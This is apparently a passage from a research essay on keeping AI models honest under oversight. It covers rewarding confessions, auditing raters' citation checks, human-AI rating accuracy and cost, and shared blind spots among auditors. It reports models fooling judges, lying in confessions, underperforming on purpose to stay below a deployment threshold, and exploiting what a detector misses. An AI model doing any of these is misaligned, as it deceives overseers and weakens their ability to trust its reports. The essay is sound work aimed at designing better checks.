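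In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by arguing that the truth is usually easier to defend. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Cheating earns a higher expected reward for the answer. But honesty earns a higher expected reward for the confession as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time, and a specific fault is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out.

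Rewarding confessions encourages honesty only if the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials. A judge that can't see the log has no more reason to doubt "I opened all forty sheets" in a confession than in the report. If it accepts 90% of such denials and 85% of admissions, the model still earns more reward by lying. Giving the confession judge the log would make the method much safer and take little extra work.

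The evidence that the training makes models more honest is also weaker than it looks. The model already confessed fairly well when asked, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions even before training, so there was little lying to remove. Barak and colleagues found that after a later round of training, the model more often stated outright that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction, where before it might have said it was unsure. Results got worse on one test, which told the model it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. Most other failures came from real confusion about what the instructions meant. A confession may also leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

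Prompting a model for a self-report may achieve less than training it to write one. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model was prompted to write a structured record in the same response as its main answer. The record mirrored the answer, so it was a poor check on what the answer left out.

A model's admissions of failure are unpredictable when training doesn't reward them. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Use of the phrase "Thanks for the question" varied just as widely when no rule governed it. When the researchers taught the model to use the phrase only after a certain marker,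 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly to the end. These results are a reason to reward admissions explicitly, and to distrust any experiment that compares one trained model with one untrained model, since the difference could be luck.

People respond only a little to a similar incentive. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a survey in which John and colleagues asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices. Telling them that a scoring rule rewarded truthful answers slightly increased admissions.

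### Giving raters a different task

Telling raters to prefer answers with sources would probably backfire, because irrelevant citations already win votes and few people open them. Having raters open some of the sources would be better. Suppose four of a report's twelve citations don't support their claims. A rater who opens one at random has a 33% chance of finding a bad one, and a rater who opens three has a 75% chance. If raters open three citations in every report, a penalty of just over 0.5 points would, on average, outweigh a 0.4-point gain from bad citations.

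A developer can also tell raters to assume that work is copied, as Gupta and Pruthi told their experts. Raters should then catch more copying, but also make more false accusations. If raters have to name the source, a second person can easily check each accusation.

Second opinions help less than one might expect. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. They compared the results with those of an AI rater that searched the web, and of a mixed system that sent people only the sentences the AI rated with low confidence. The hours in the table are calculated from the study's averages of 25 judgments an hour and 5.5 judgments per sentence.

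| Who judged the sentence | Accuracy | Human hours per 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% | 40 |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% | 218 |
| AI rater | 87.7% | 0 |
| AI rater, with a majority vote on unsure cases | 89.3% | 32 |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | Similar, if people work at the same speed |

People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. This advantage disappeared as people gained practice, so a developer would have to keep testing whether the help still improves people's judgments.

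### What the checks cost

For whole reports, the time required depends mostly on how long a thorough audit takes. Suppose ordinary rating takes ten minutes per report and an audit takes an hour. Rating 1,000 reports takes 167 hours. Auditing 20% of them adds 200 hours, or 400 hours if the less reliable auditor has to audit 40%. Opening three citations in every report adds about 120 hours if each takes as long as one of the judgments in the table, but this won't reveal whether the system opened the laboratory's records.

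Confessions and simulated outcomes take almost no human time, only computing. Real outcomes are the hardest to get, because somebody has to sample the wells and the developer has to wait for the results. It probably makes sense to collect confessions for every report and have auditors check a random sample plus the reports that look most suspicious. The random sample matters because a model could learn to avoid looking suspicious.

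### Shared blind spots and failures that never surface

An auditor who makes the same mistakes as the raters adds little. If five people were each right 75% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority was right 81% of the time, which suggests that people shared many of their mistakes. The AI rater's mistakes overlapped less with people's. On the sentences where it was unsure, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. So adding a different kind of auditor is better than adding more of the same kind.

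These figures measure shared mistakes but not how those mistakes affect training. Li and colleagues warn that training would push a model towards an auditor's blind spots, but they didn't test an unreliable auditor. Cundy and Gleave's experiment is the closest test, and its models learned to exploit what the detector missed.

Nobody seems to have tested the objection that some failures are never discovered. In the shop study, buyers found out whether their product was suitable, but people who bought nothing learned nothing more. A customer who was wrongly told that no television had 8K resolution would have gone home satisfied with the assistant's honesty. Similarly, if the invented figures for the wells are slightly too high, the town may pay for a filter it doesn't need, and clean tap water will seem to confirm the report.
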